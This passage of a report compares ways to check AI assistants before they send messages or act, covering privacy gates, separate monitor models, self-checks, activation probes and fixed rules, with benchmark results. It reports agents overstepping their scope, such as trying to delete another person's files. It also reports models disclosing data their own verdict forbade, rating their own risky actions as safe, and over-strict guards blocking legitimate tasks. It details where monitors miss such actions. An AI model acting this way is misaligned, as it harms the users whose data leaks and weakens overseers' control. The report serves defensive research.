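| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Only about 7% of the actions had to wait for a review. When the reviewer refuses an action, it gives Codex its reasons, and in more than half of cases Codex then finds an acceptable alternative, so a refusal often doesn't block the task. The reviewer also stopped 90.3% of a set of invented cases in which an overeager agent would have transferred data unintentionally, weakened security or done something irreversible. But those tests covered coding agents and don't show how well a reviewer would judge what to tell an employer about an illness.

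For a personal assistant, the natural boundary is between reading the user's data and sending something to another person. A larger share of its actions would probably need review, because much of its job is writing to people. Some actions inside the boundary also matter for privacy. If the assistant saves a friend's diagnosis to its memory, nothing has leaked yet, but the entry may not record who told the user or on what terms, and that information would then be missing when a later email draws on it.

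#### Muse and its Sentinel

Meta's Muse, which launched on September 8, 2026, combines a gate at this point with other safeguards. In his account of the design, Sheasha assumes that the agent will make mistakes and sometimes come under attack, so the system around it has to limit the damage.

Each user's dedicated virtual computer has two isolated parts. One, the "runtime cell", holds the user's working files, the tools Muse uses and the program that runs the agent. The other holds security services and more sensitive data. Administrator rights inside the cell don't carry over to the rest of the machine, which should prevent a malfunctioning agent from tampering with the services that check it.

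One of the services outside the cell runs a separate set of models and classifiers that inspect what goes into Muse's core model and what comes out. Sheasha says they help to control "frontier risk", which usually means severe harm from very capable models, and to detect threats such as instructions hidden in a web page. Neither purpose is the same as noticing that an honest email discloses more than it should.

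Every interaction between Muse and the outside world passes through the Sentinel, which allows the action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Press reports differ on what kind of system the Sentinel is. Mathrubhumi (2026) calls it a "dedicated secondary monitoring agent", which suggests a model, while Axios calls it only a separate system. Sheasha says the agent "can't override" it, but either a model or a set of fixed rules could have that authority.

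Fixed rules can easily enforce a permission such as "Muse may send email from this account", but they are much worse at telling whether a particular email reveals too much. Axios reports that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, and that lower-risk actions can go ahead once the user has authorised them. An action within those limits can still disclose too much. In the incident that Sataua reported, the design didn't prevent Muse from giving a seller's home address to a Marketplace buyer.

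#### Comparable checks in Chrome and dots

Google uses a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, to check the actions that Gemini, its AI model, plans in the Chrome browser. One feature the Critic guards is auto browse, which can find items that match a picture and add them to a shopping cart, as Google's *The new era of browsing* explains. The Critic approves or vetoes an action after Gemini plans it and before the browser carries it out. After a veto, the Critic sends feedback so that Gemini can plan again, and Gemini can hand control back to the user if its plans keep failing. Chrome also tries to get the user's permission before it sends a message or completes a purchase.

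The Critic mainly checks whether an action serves the user's stated goal. This is a sensible way to catch an assistant that has strayed from that goal, but it would probably miss most of the leaks that *PrivacyFlow* found, because they occurred on steps where the agent completed its task. A privacy monitor therefore also has to check whether the action discloses more than the goal and the norms allow.

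OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a comparable, separate check before a dot acts, as well as a computer for each dot and Custom Rules in which users set their preferences. Dots have been available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide since December 2, 2026, so an ordinary consumer subscription now includes checks of this kind.

A developer who can build only one check should probably put it at the tool call, where it can cover the most ways of disclosing data to other people. Minimising is a good addition for narrow tasks such as booking a table, where the other party's needs are easy to predict. Checking drafts separately adds less if the tool-call check already reads the full text of each outgoing message, although an earlier check can save the assistant some wasted work.

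### How much the monitor should see

A monitor at the tool call might receive only the outgoing message, or everything the assistant has read. Google's Critic for Chrome receives only metadata about the proposed action, and no unfiltered web content. Parker explains that this keeps malicious pages from influencing the Critic directly, and accepts that it has less context as a result. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex considers the user's intent, the surrounding environment, the security policy and the likely effects. Trębacz and colleagues explain that it will approve an action that looks risky if the user explicitly asked for it.

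Withholding context from the monitor makes sense as a defence against attacks, but it makes ordinary privacy mistakes harder to catch. Under contextual integrity, the verdict depends on who the recipient is and on what terms the information was shared, and the message itself often shows neither. Suppose an assistant is about to send this email to someone named Priya:

"Sam can't make Thursday because he's having surgery. Could we meet on Monday instead?"

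The right verdict changes as the monitor receives more information.

| What the monitor sees | What this adds | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The draft alone | Sam's health information is going to an unknown person | Ask the user |
| The user's request as well | The user wrote, "Tell Priya why Sam can't come, and find another day" | Allow |
| The full history as well | Priya is a client, and Sam had written, "Please keep the surgery between us" | Block, and suggest "Sam isn't available on Thursday" |
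| The assistant's reasoning as well | The assistant assumed that Priya already knew, but nothing in the history supports this | Still block |

A monitor that sees only the draft works little better than a filter that searches for medical words, because it can't tell whether Priya is a client or the person who schedules the surgeon's appointments. A cautious monitor would ask the user about nearly every message that mentions someone's health, and most of those questions would be unnecessary.

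The user's request gives the disclosure a purpose and shows that the user wanted Priya to have an explanation, so the assistant no longer seems to have mentioned the surgery on its own initiative. But this is weaker evidence than if the surgery were the user's own, because the user can't consent on Sam's behalf and may have written "tell Priya why" without remembering what Sam had asked. Allowing the email is reasonable on this evidence but turns out to be wrong.

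The terms on which Sam shared the news appear in the history, but not in the draft or the request. However, a full history takes more time and money to process, and the one sentence that matters may be among thousands of messages. Extra data can also make a monitor's judgement worse, as happened when Ghalebikesabi and colleagues gave one of their form-filling monitors the user's profile. This is only indirect evidence about message histories, but it is a good reason to test each addition to what the monitor sees.

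A compromise is to give the monitor the draft, the request, a description of the recipient, and the passages that the facts in the draft came from. Here, that would include Sam's message about the surgery. The software that carries out tool calls can log which messages the assistant opened, so finding the passages shouldn't be difficult. However, the assistant may never have opened the relevant message. If Sam had asked for secrecy in a second email, the monitor would need to search for it. To keep most checks short, it could search only when the subject is sensitive, such as health.

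Unlike the other additions, the assistant's reasoning, meaning the text that many models write while working towards an answer, adds no new facts about Sam or Priya if the monitor already has the full history. It can still be useful because it shows how the assistant interpreted the facts, including any guesses it made. A wrong assumption about what the recipient already knows can cause a leak, as it often did in Mireshghallah and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT. A monitor that reads "Priya already knows about the surgery" can look for evidence that she does and find none.

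The monitor may simply accept the assistant's reasoning as true, even though it is an argument for sending the message, written by the model that is trying to send it. The monitor could then treat a confident guess about what Priya knows as a fact. A developer could reduce this risk by having the monitor reach a verdict before it reads the reasoning, then letting the reasoning make that verdict stricter but never more lenient. Under this rule, the assistant's guess about Priya couldn't get the email approved, and the monitor would still send the email back with the suggestion to leave out the surgery.

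## Choosing what does the checking

A second model is one of several ways to check a draft before the assistant sends it. A developer can also ask the assistant to check its own draft, give the draft to several other models, read the assistant's internal activity, or use fixed rules. These options differ greatly in cost and miss different mistakes.

### The assistant checks itself

The easiest check to add is an instruction in the assistant's own prompt, but a general instruction does little. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a prompt about discretion and respect for privacy. They tested it on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 cases in which an assistant has already looked up some data and has to write the final message. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised private information 98% of the time, but it still leaked in 33% of cases. In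 the leaks the researchers read, the model's written reasoning focused on finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a longer prompt that makes the assistant consider privacy in writing before it acts:

1. The assistant lists every information flow that its message might create, with the five parameters of contextual integrity. Each entry covers one type of information, and the assistant starts a new entry when the time, place, people or purpose changes.
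2. For each flow, it decides whether the task needs the information and whether this recipient may have it, and writes down a yes or a no.
3. It writes the message. It may not quote or paraphrase anything marked "no", and puts a high-level summary in its place.

The developer can also add a written privacy guideline. In the prompt's example, a user wants to send a colleague, Maria, a reply about the quarterly report and a medical appointment. The assistant lists the sales figures, the meeting to review them and the appointment as separate items, and rejects only the appointment.

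PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3%, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, from 36.1% to 7.3%. GPT-4o's average helpfulness score fell from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. The models leaked more when Wang and colleagues let them judge the information flows without writing the judgements down. GPT-4o's leak rate rose from 8.3% to 11.4%, and that of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, rose from 15.9% to 30.6%.

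The optional guideline lowered GPT-4o's rate by another point and did not change Qwen3-14B's. It also calls for replacing precise dates, times and places with phrases such as "early spring", so an assistant that followed it could not send a calendar invitation. *Capable but Careless* gives a shorter self-check with a similar problem. One of its four conditions excludes anything from a private file or an unrelated app unless the user named it, so an assistant booking a specialist appointment would have to leave out the referral letter if the user forgot to mention it.

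#### What happens with a third tool

Wang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, on cases with two or three tools. In the static version, the model receives a fixed record of earlier tool calls and writes only the last message. In the live version, another agent sends the request and the model searches real Gmail and Notion accounts. In the "without" column, o3 had only the general instruction about discretion.

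| Test | Leak rate without PrivacyChecker | Leak rate with it | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tools, static | 17.4% | 7.3% | 58% |
| Two tools, live | 24.3% | 6.7% | 72% |
| Three tools, static | 22.6% | 16.4% | 27% |
| Three tools, live | 28.6% | 16.7% | 42% |

PrivacyChecker helps in every row, but much less with three tools. Wang and colleagues read the failures and found that many came from flows that the model had missed or described ambiguously when listing them, and a flow that isn't listed is never judged. By contrast, they found that in DeepSeek-R1's 36 failures on the original cases, the model had missed the flow in only three and misjudged it in 18. Listing the flows may therefore become the weak step as the number of sources grows, although this comparison is between two different models.

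The researchers did not test other possible explanations. With only 36 three-tool cases, the live improvement amounts to about four cases and the static one to about two, so chance could account for some of the difference. The researchers also wrote new cases for the three-tool test, which may be harder for reasons unrelated to the extra tool. Running the same cases with and without the third tool would help settle this.

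#### Why a correct verdict isn't enough

In another 11 of DeepSeek-R1's 36 failures, the model marked the flow "no" and then disclosed the information anyway. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the models the correct description of the sensitive flow and told them explicitly not to share the information. GPT-4o still leaked it in 4.3% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 9.8%. In a self-check, the same model writes both the verdict and the message, and nothing forces the message to follow the verdict.

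A developer with access to the model can try to train it to protect privacy. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes an experiment that rewarded models for completing a task while disclosing only appropriate information. Prompting Mistral 7B, a small open model, to reason about privacy cut its leak rate from 47.9% to 28.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 1.78 to 1.17. After training, it leaked in 31.1% of cases and scored 1.84 for helpfulness. Training seems to have removed the excess caution, but a model that leaks in 31% of cases would still need another check.

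### One separate model

A gate can enforce a separate model's verdict regardless of what the assistant would otherwise write. Each check requires at least one more model call. The evidence is mixed on whether a separate model, which doesn't also have to finish the user's task, gives more accurate verdicts.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues got most of their improvement on web forms by separating the monitor from the model that filled in the fields. When Wang and colleagues tested that kind of monitor on PrivacyLens, it prevented fewer leaks than PrivacyChecker, in which the assistant checks its own message. With GPT-4o, the leak rate was 14.4% with the separate monitor and 8.3% with PrivacyChecker, though the monitor's helpfulness score was slightly higher (2.52 against 2.45). The results for a Qwen3 model were similar. However, the monitor was originally designed to check one form field at a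 time, while an email can contain a dozen facts. PrivacyChecker may have prevented more leaks because it went through those facts one by one, not because the assistant was a better judge of its own message.

*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of check on the same simulated conversations. In each conversation, one person's agent has shared personal data with an assistant, and a third party's agent asks the assistant for it. Only some of the items are fine to pass on. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and the results for the separate checkers are averages over five fairly small models.

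| Check | Private items withheld | Shareable items shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 81.2% |
| General privacy instruction to the assistant | 48.1% | 73.1% |
| Guard model that allows or blocks each message | 47.0% | 82.0% |
| Instructor model that advises before the assistant writes | 75.9% | 86.9% |

The guard let through more than half of the private items. Wen and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it wrongly treated passing on sensitive data as acceptable because the history showed that nobody had blocked the data from reaching the assistant. A patient's message to a doctor also arrives unblocked, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to forward it. A developer could address this particular mistake by stating in the guard's prompt that permission to receive information isn't permission to share it.

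The instructor did much better. It reads each piece of incoming data, such as an email, and tells the assistant what it may share before the assistant drafts a reply. A specific instruction like "Decline the request for credit score" is easier to follow than a general principle. But the instructor only gives advice, so a developer who needs a firm guarantee would still need a gate after it.

Training the guard on past failures made it stricter without making it very useful. In new scenarios, the trained guard withheld 83.6% of private items, but the share of acceptable items that got through fell from 79.3% to 69.0%. An improved prompt with no second model did better on both measures, with 85.1% and 82.7%. When the guard blocked a message, the assistant received only a privacy violation error. This often didn't show which part to change, so the assistant sent similar versions until it stopped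 and shared nothing. This is a problem with guards that, unlike OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, don't give reasons.

Models trained for general safety were no better as guards or instructors. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because some learned to recognise broadly harmful content, while others need a detailed written policy that nobody has supplied. A developer therefore shouldn't expect an off-the-shelf moderation model to work as a privacy monitor.

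A check outside the assistant can also edit the message instead of blocking it. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested their company's own assistant, Fo, with its guardrails on and off. In scenarios where a private detail could end up in a message that others would read, Fo kept the detail private in 79% of runs without the guardrails and 91% with them. The assistant still wrote things like a relative's diagnosis into its drafts, and the guardrail usually removed them before delivery. But in most of the messages it changed, the guardrail removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates. Olieslagers and colleagues report that these removals didn't change any graded outcome, though recipients sometimes lacked information they needed. The test measured the product's guardrails as a whole, so it provides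 little evidence about which kind of checker to use.

### Several models that divide the work

A single model that has to interpret a conversation, spot what is private and write a useful message may do all three badly. Li, Sun and colleagues, in *1-2-3 Check*, make this argument in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference. They call the problem "cognitive overload", and add that language models are poor at ignoring information in front of them. Their solution is to divide the work between three models:

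- The extractor reads the source text and lists the events in it.
- The checker labels each event as private or public.
- The executor writes the final message or summary.

The checker can pass on everything with the private parts labelled, or only the public parts. The developer also decides whether the executor sees the original text. Showing it the original helps it recover facts that the other models missed, but also exposes it to the private facts.

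Li and colleagues tested these arrangements on the meeting summaries from ConfAIde, where the model has to include a fact that everyone needs and leave out a secret. They also gave a single model the same steps in one prompt, which is a good test of the overload argument. The table shows some of the results, with the best three-model arrangement for each writer. "Either mistake" is the share of summaries that revealed the secret, left out the needed fact, or both.

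| Arrangement | Revealed the secret | Left out the needed fact | Either mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one model | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o, one model given the same steps | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o, three models, labels passed on, original hidden | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one model | 29.5% | 23.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one model given the same steps | 3.0% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
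| Llama 3.1 70B, three models, public parts only, original shown | 3.0% | 19.5% | 20.5% |

The single model with the extra steps leaked very little, so leaks alone don't support the overload argument. Instead, it left out too much, especially with GPT-4o. Dividing the work reduced those omissions, with a few more leaks for GPT-4o but no more for Llama. This gives the argument some support, but the margins of error on the combined figures are about five to eight points. Li and colleagues also picked the best of eight multi-model arrangements after seeing the results, so the true advantage is probably smaller than the table shows.

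The best arrangement for one model worked poorly for the other. When the three Llama models passed on labelled private material and the executor saw the original, 42% of the summaries contained a mistake, twice the rate of the best arrangement. In a two-model version, hiding both the private parts and the original from Llama's writer cut leaks to 0.5%, but the writer left out the needed fact 47% of the time. A writer that can't see the original can't restore a fact that an earlier model wrongly dropped. Li and colleagues recommend using a strong model for checking, because later stages depend on its labels.

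The three-model design was then tested on PrivacyLens with six models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the share of messages without a leak rose by 15 to 19 points with hardly any loss of helpfulness. With o3, that share rose above 92%, but helpfulness fell below 1.6 out of 3, which many users would find too low.

The models run one after another, so each stage adds computation and delay. Developers also have to write the list of event types and the privacy rules by hand for each field, such as medicine or law. The design makes most sense for summaries and long emails, where there is a lot of material to sort.

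### Reading the assistant's internal activity

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent information the model has computed about the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations and tests for one feature. In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) built a probe to detect requests for information that the person asking shouldn't have.

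To train it, they ran labelled requests through the model and saved the activations from a chosen layer. Some requests asked for permitted information and others for forbidden information. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here finds a set of weights separating the two groups. When a new request arrives, the filter computes

s = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_d w_d

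where the a's are the activations, the w's are the learned weights and d is the number of activations in the list. If s reaches a set threshold, the system refuses the request before the assistant writes anything. For longer conversations, another version adds up the changes in the activations from turn to turn, so it can flag a conversation that is gradually moving towards forbidden information.

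The probe's main advantage is that it needs little extra computation, because the assistant has to compute the activations anyway. Das and Fioretto compared the probe with Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, on individual requests to an agent that handles insurance enquiries.

| Measure, per request | NeuroFilter | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Added calculations | About 7,000 | About 2.7 trillion |
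| Added delay | 0.055 milliseconds | 381 milliseconds |
| Added memory | 7 kilobytes | 1.93 gigabytes |
| Acceptable requests wrongly flagged | 0% | 76% |

In tests on longer conversations, a set of model-based firewalls added 2.8 seconds per query and removed so much data that the agent couldn't complete any of the legitimate tasks.

Using NeuroFilter instead of Llama Guard 4 saves a single user little time. In a full run, the agent took about 6.0 seconds with no check or with NeuroFilter, and 6.4 seconds with Llama Guard 4. Few people would notice the difference in an assistant that spends minutes on an errand. The company running the assistant would care more, because it pays for the extra model call on every request from every user.

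NeuroFilter's main limitation as a privacy monitor is that it screens incoming requests, not the assistant's replies. Suppose a clinic asks why a patient needs an appointment, and the assistant replies with the patient's whole psychiatric history. The question was reasonable, so the filter has nothing to flag. Many ordinary leaks happen because an assistant volunteers too much in reply to a fair request. A developer could train a similar probe on activations recorded while the assistant writes, but NeuroFilter's results wouldn't show how well that probe worked. The forbidden requests in the tests also came from simulated users deliberately trying to get the data, and these may be easier to detect than forbidden requests made in good faith.

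The probe is also narrow. Das and Fioretto trained one for the insurance scenario and one for scheduling, and the two sets of weights had almost nothing in common. A probe for general harmfulness never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance requests, where guessing would have given 50%. A personal assistant deals with clinics, employers, schools, friends and shops, and might need a probe for each. The researchers found a possible shortcut in training probes for individual types of information and combining them. In the insurance scenario, this gave over 93.5% accuracy at most of the model's later layers.

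Developers should also retrain the probe when they update the assistant, since most of the probes Das and Fioretto tested became less accurate after the model had further training. Retraining takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents its model from another developer through a text interface can't use this method. The probe also produces only a score, so the assistant can't use it to work out what to remove, and the user gets no reason for the refusal.

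### Fixed rules with no model in the decision

Every checker that relies on a model can give different answers to the same question. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this by taking the decision away from the model. The system is for organisations such as clinics, where staff use an assistant to find documents. A program between the assistant and the document store gives the assistant only what the person asking is allowed to see.

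Each document has a label that a person wrote in advance. It includes a sensitivity level and a list of roles that may receive the document. The program permits a request only if all of these conditions hold:

- The person's role is on the document's list.
- The role applies in the current setting, so a doctor doing administrative work doesn't count as a doctor.
- If the document is about an individual, the person has an assigned relationship with that individual, such as being the patient's own doctor.

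The program doesn't read the wording of the request, so rephrasing it can't change the answer. Thornton and colleagues tested every combination of 24 fictional people and 105 synthetic documents, and all 2,520 decisions matched the written policy. This confirms that they built the program correctly, but doesn't show whether the policy was a good one.

Writing the labels takes the most work, so the researchers tested whether language models could do it. Six recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, one of them in two settings, labelled the same documents. They chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents but were much worse at choosing who should receive them, getting the exact list of roles right for 23% to 80%. Depending on the model, using its labels meant that documents were released in 9 to 64 cases where the human policy would have refused, and blocked in 26 to 100 cases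 where it would have permitted release.

The models' decisions also varied from one run to the next. When Thornton and colleagues had each model label the documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed. Taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. For Claude Sonnet 5, it wrongly released more documents than any of the five individual runs. One person wrote the reference labels, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, but that can't explain why a model's decisions changed between runs. The researchers argue that a document's contents don't determine who should have it, and that someone accountable has to decide.

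Fixed rules give up a lot of flexibility in return for consistency:

- A label covers a whole document, so the program can't release only the relevant part of a referral letter.
- The list contains roles and not named people, so it can't easily express "my sister may know this, but my brother may not".
- The program ignores the request, so a user can't make an exception by explaining why this recipient needs the information.
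- The rules control what the assistant receives, but not what it says afterwards.

The design would need changes for a personal assistant. Users are allowed to read everything in their own mailboxes, so a rule about who is asking would block almost nothing. The program would have to check the recipient of each outgoing message instead, and someone would have to label years of email. Few users would label it by hand, and if a model did it, the labels would be unstable again. Thornton and colleagues suggest having a model describe each document and a person approve the list of recipients, but they haven't tested this. A user could perhaps approve rules for broad groups, such as never sending health information to work contacts, and leave the rest to a model.

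Rules about wording can also miss meaning. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) discusses a check that looks for words such as "yes" or "confirm" before an agent takes a binding action, and describes a separate model as more accurate. A reply such as "Yes, but don't tell Priya about the surgery" would pass the word check. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which combines fixed rules with model-based checks, found that the rules were predictable and cheap to run but could not catch violations that break none of them.

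### How the five compare

| Checker | How it decides | Added cost | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant itself | Lists the flows in its message and judges each one | Extra text for the assistant to read and write | Misses flows, or ignores its own verdict |
| One separate model | Judges a message or advises the assistant | At least one model call per check | Misreads the history, or blocks without a usable reason |
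| Several models | Extract, label and write in separate steps | Several model calls in sequence | Passes early mistakes on to later models |
| Activation probe | Scores the assistant's internal activity | Almost nothing after training | Misses leaks in replies to fair requests, and needs training for each setting |
| Fixed rules | Compares labels with a written policy | Little computing, but a lot of labelling | Can't handle exceptions or mixed documents |

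On this evidence, a reasonable starting point is a separate model that lists the flows in each outgoing message, judges them one by one and tells the assistant what to change. Fixed rules can block the few things that should never be sent, such as passwords. Adding PrivacyChecker's steps to the assistant's own prompt is also worthwhile, because it takes little effort and should leave fewer mistakes for the separate model to catch. A self-check alone is hard to recommend for sensitive data when nothing enforces its verdict.

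No study has yet run all five on the same data, and some of the most useful smaller comparisons are also missing. For example, no study has given the same model the same flow-by-flow questions both inside the assistant and as a separate monitor with a gate. Wang and colleagues came close by giving o3 PrivacyChecker as a separate tool to call before sending an email. In live tests with a single agent, the leak rate was 5.3% with the tool and 8.0% with the same check in the assistant's prompt. When another agent sent the request, the rates were 8.7% with the tool and 6.7% with the check in the prompt. These differences amount to three or four cases out of 150. The test also had no gate that could stop the email, because it relied on the assistant to follow instructions to call the tool and obey the result.

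Li and colleagues compared a three-model system with one model doing the whole job, but not with a writer and a single separate monitor, which would be cheaper than three models. Nobody has compared how well an activation probe and a model that reads drafts catch ordinary oversharing, or compared fixed rules with either of them on the same mailbox. These tests should also record what each check costs. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026) measures both leakage and checking costs for assistants that write email. The same measurements for all five kinds of checker would show whether the more expensive ones reduce leakage enough to justify their cost.

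## Allowing for an assistant trained to be helpful

Training an assistant to be helpful can cause it to leak information even when no attacker is involved. It can also make those leaks harder for a monitor to catch, because they look like good work.

### How helpfulness training leads to leaks

Suppose a user writes, "Let my landlord know the rent will be late." The assistant searches the mailbox for the landlord's address, comes across a letter about the user's redundancy, and tells the landlord that the rent will be late because the user has lost their job. When the landlord asks how long the user's savings will last, the assistant looks up the balance and answers.

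The assistant has treated everything it can read as usable, taken a broad request as permission to explain, and answered a question because someone asked. This would be fine if the assistant were talking to its own user, but the reader is somebody else, which makes it a leak.

Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, tested whether training of this kind damages a model's judgement about privacy. They generated 3,000 office requests, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, and paired each with two equally effective responses. In one, the assistant asked the user before drawing on other emails, files or logs. In the other, it decided for itself what was relevant and used it. None of the examples contained a privacy violation. The researchers then fine-tuned six older models on one set of responses or the other. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model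 on a smaller set of examples.)

For the PrivacyLens test, the models had to choose the right option in each case. Models that had practised using data without asking lost 70.2% of their original accuracy on average, while models that had practised asking lost less than 1.5%. Both sets of responses were equally useful, so usefulness alone can't explain the difference. The loss seems to come from rewarding a model for using whatever data it can reach.

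The effect was smaller on CIMemories (about 15%) and with real training data. Fine-tuning two models on emotionally supportive conversations cut their PrivacyLens accuracy by 20% to 24%, and customer-support conversations cut it by 17% to 19%. School maths problems had almost no effect. These results show that ordinary, well-meant data can cause the problem, but not how much accuracy commercial assistants have lost, because a large developer would probably mix privacy examples into its training.

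There is also good evidence that agents read broad requests as permission, though it comes from coding. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls an agent "overeager" if it takes reasonable-looking steps towards the user's goal without the user's approval. A survey called *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test for this behaviour in 500 scenarios. When the testers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the overeager rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

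The wording of the request mattered just as much in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The agents proposed changing something outside the permitted scope in at most 3% of requests that named the exact item, but in 34% to 63% of requests that gave only a range of ticket numbers. In one example, the agent tried to delete another person's files. The researchers then added to each request a sentence stating which items the agent could change, and reran every task with all three agents. None of the 384 reruns produced an out-of-scope proposal.

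An assistant would probably also respond well to "Tell my landlord only that the rent will be two weeks late." But few people give instructions this specific, because they don't know what the assistant will find in their mailbox.

### When the monitor has the same habits

A monitor built from the same model as the assistant, or from a similar one, may also favour whatever finishes the task. Nobody has measured this directly for personal messages, but researchers have tested several parts of the idea.

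Goel and colleagues' result is worrying here because their questions tested the models' judgement, which a monitor needs. A developer who fine-tunes a model to be proactive and then uses it as both assistant and monitor could weaken both. Ordinary tests might not reveal this, because after the training on supportive and customer-service conversations, scores on a general safety test changed by at most 2%, and scores on a common-sense test held steady or improved.

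A model also tends to be lenient about what it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared as something the model itself had just written. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias.

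This bias is a weakness of self-checks, but a separate monitor can largely avoid it. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias arose when the action appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation, not when the model was merely told it had written the action. As far as this bias is concerned, a developer can therefore use the same model for both jobs, provided the monitor receives the draft as fresh input.

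A fresh conversation doesn't remove blind spots that two models share. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had two Google models and two OpenAI models label the same agent messages as leaking or not. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two same-company pairs scored 0.50 and 0.51, and the four mixed pairs scored between 0.35 and 0.51. Models from one company may agree slightly more often, but two of the mixed pairs agreed just as much, and agreement includes cases where both models are right, so this is a weak argument for buying the monitor from a different company.

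The stronger evidence is that every model makes some of the same mistakes, whoever built it. Yang and colleagues tested coding agents that each have their own permission checker, a separate model that approves or blocks actions. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. They blocked permitted actions about as often as out-of-scope ones, so they showed no clear sign of being able to tell the two apart. Stronger checking models didn't fix this. When the researchers ran the same actions through a single procedure using nine models from various developers, the miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%.

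It would be easy to blame this on a shared urge to finish the task, but the main cause was simpler. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. The agent and the checker had filled the same gap with the same generous guess. Once the researchers added the sentence stating the scope, the checkers did far better on the very same actions:

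| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: before / after | Permitted actions blocked: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% / 8% | 42% / 2% |
| Codex | 92% / 20–26% | 10% / 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% / 20% | 29% / 2% |

The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a user's own rules rarely are. Even so, a developer who wants a better monitor should probably work on telling it the rules before paying for a larger model.

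### When a leak looks useful

A leak that helps with the task can look justified. In an email to a landlord about a late payment, including the user's bank password is obviously wrong, but saying that the user was made redundant explains the delay and might win some sympathy. A monitor may catch the password every time and still allow the mention of redundancy.

Suppose an assistant writes 50 drafts that each contain a leak. A monitor that catches 90% of them misses 5. If all 50 leaks look useful, and the monitor catches only 60% of that kind, it misses 20. These rates are invented, but they show how a developer could measure a 90% catch rate on obvious leaks and then get a much lower rate when the monitor checks a helpful assistant.

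#### Claude Code's auto mode classifier

The best real-world measurement of this problem comes from a coding product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that lets Claude Code work without asking the user to approve each action. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A classifier, a language model prompted to allow or block actions, reviews everything else. The developers tuned it to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, the same kinds of error that cause ordinary privacy leaks.

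The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the results that the tools returned. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material, this time reasoning before it decides.

| Test set | What the figure measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
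|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full system missed overeager actions about three times as often as deliberate-looking attempts to send data out. At those rates, it would miss eight or nine of every 50 overeager actions and about three of every 50 deliberate-looking attempts. The comparison is rough because 52 cases is a small sample. The true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

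In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that helped enough to justify the other errors it caused. A model checking disclosures could make the same mistake with "Tell Priya why Sam can't come", which is a real instruction but doesn't clearly cover mentioning the surgery.

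The second stage's extra reasoning cut false alarms sharply but also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. Part of the increase is expected, because reducing false alarms usually means missing more real violations. Longer reasoning may also give the model more opportunity to find a reason to allow something, though Anthropic didn't test this.

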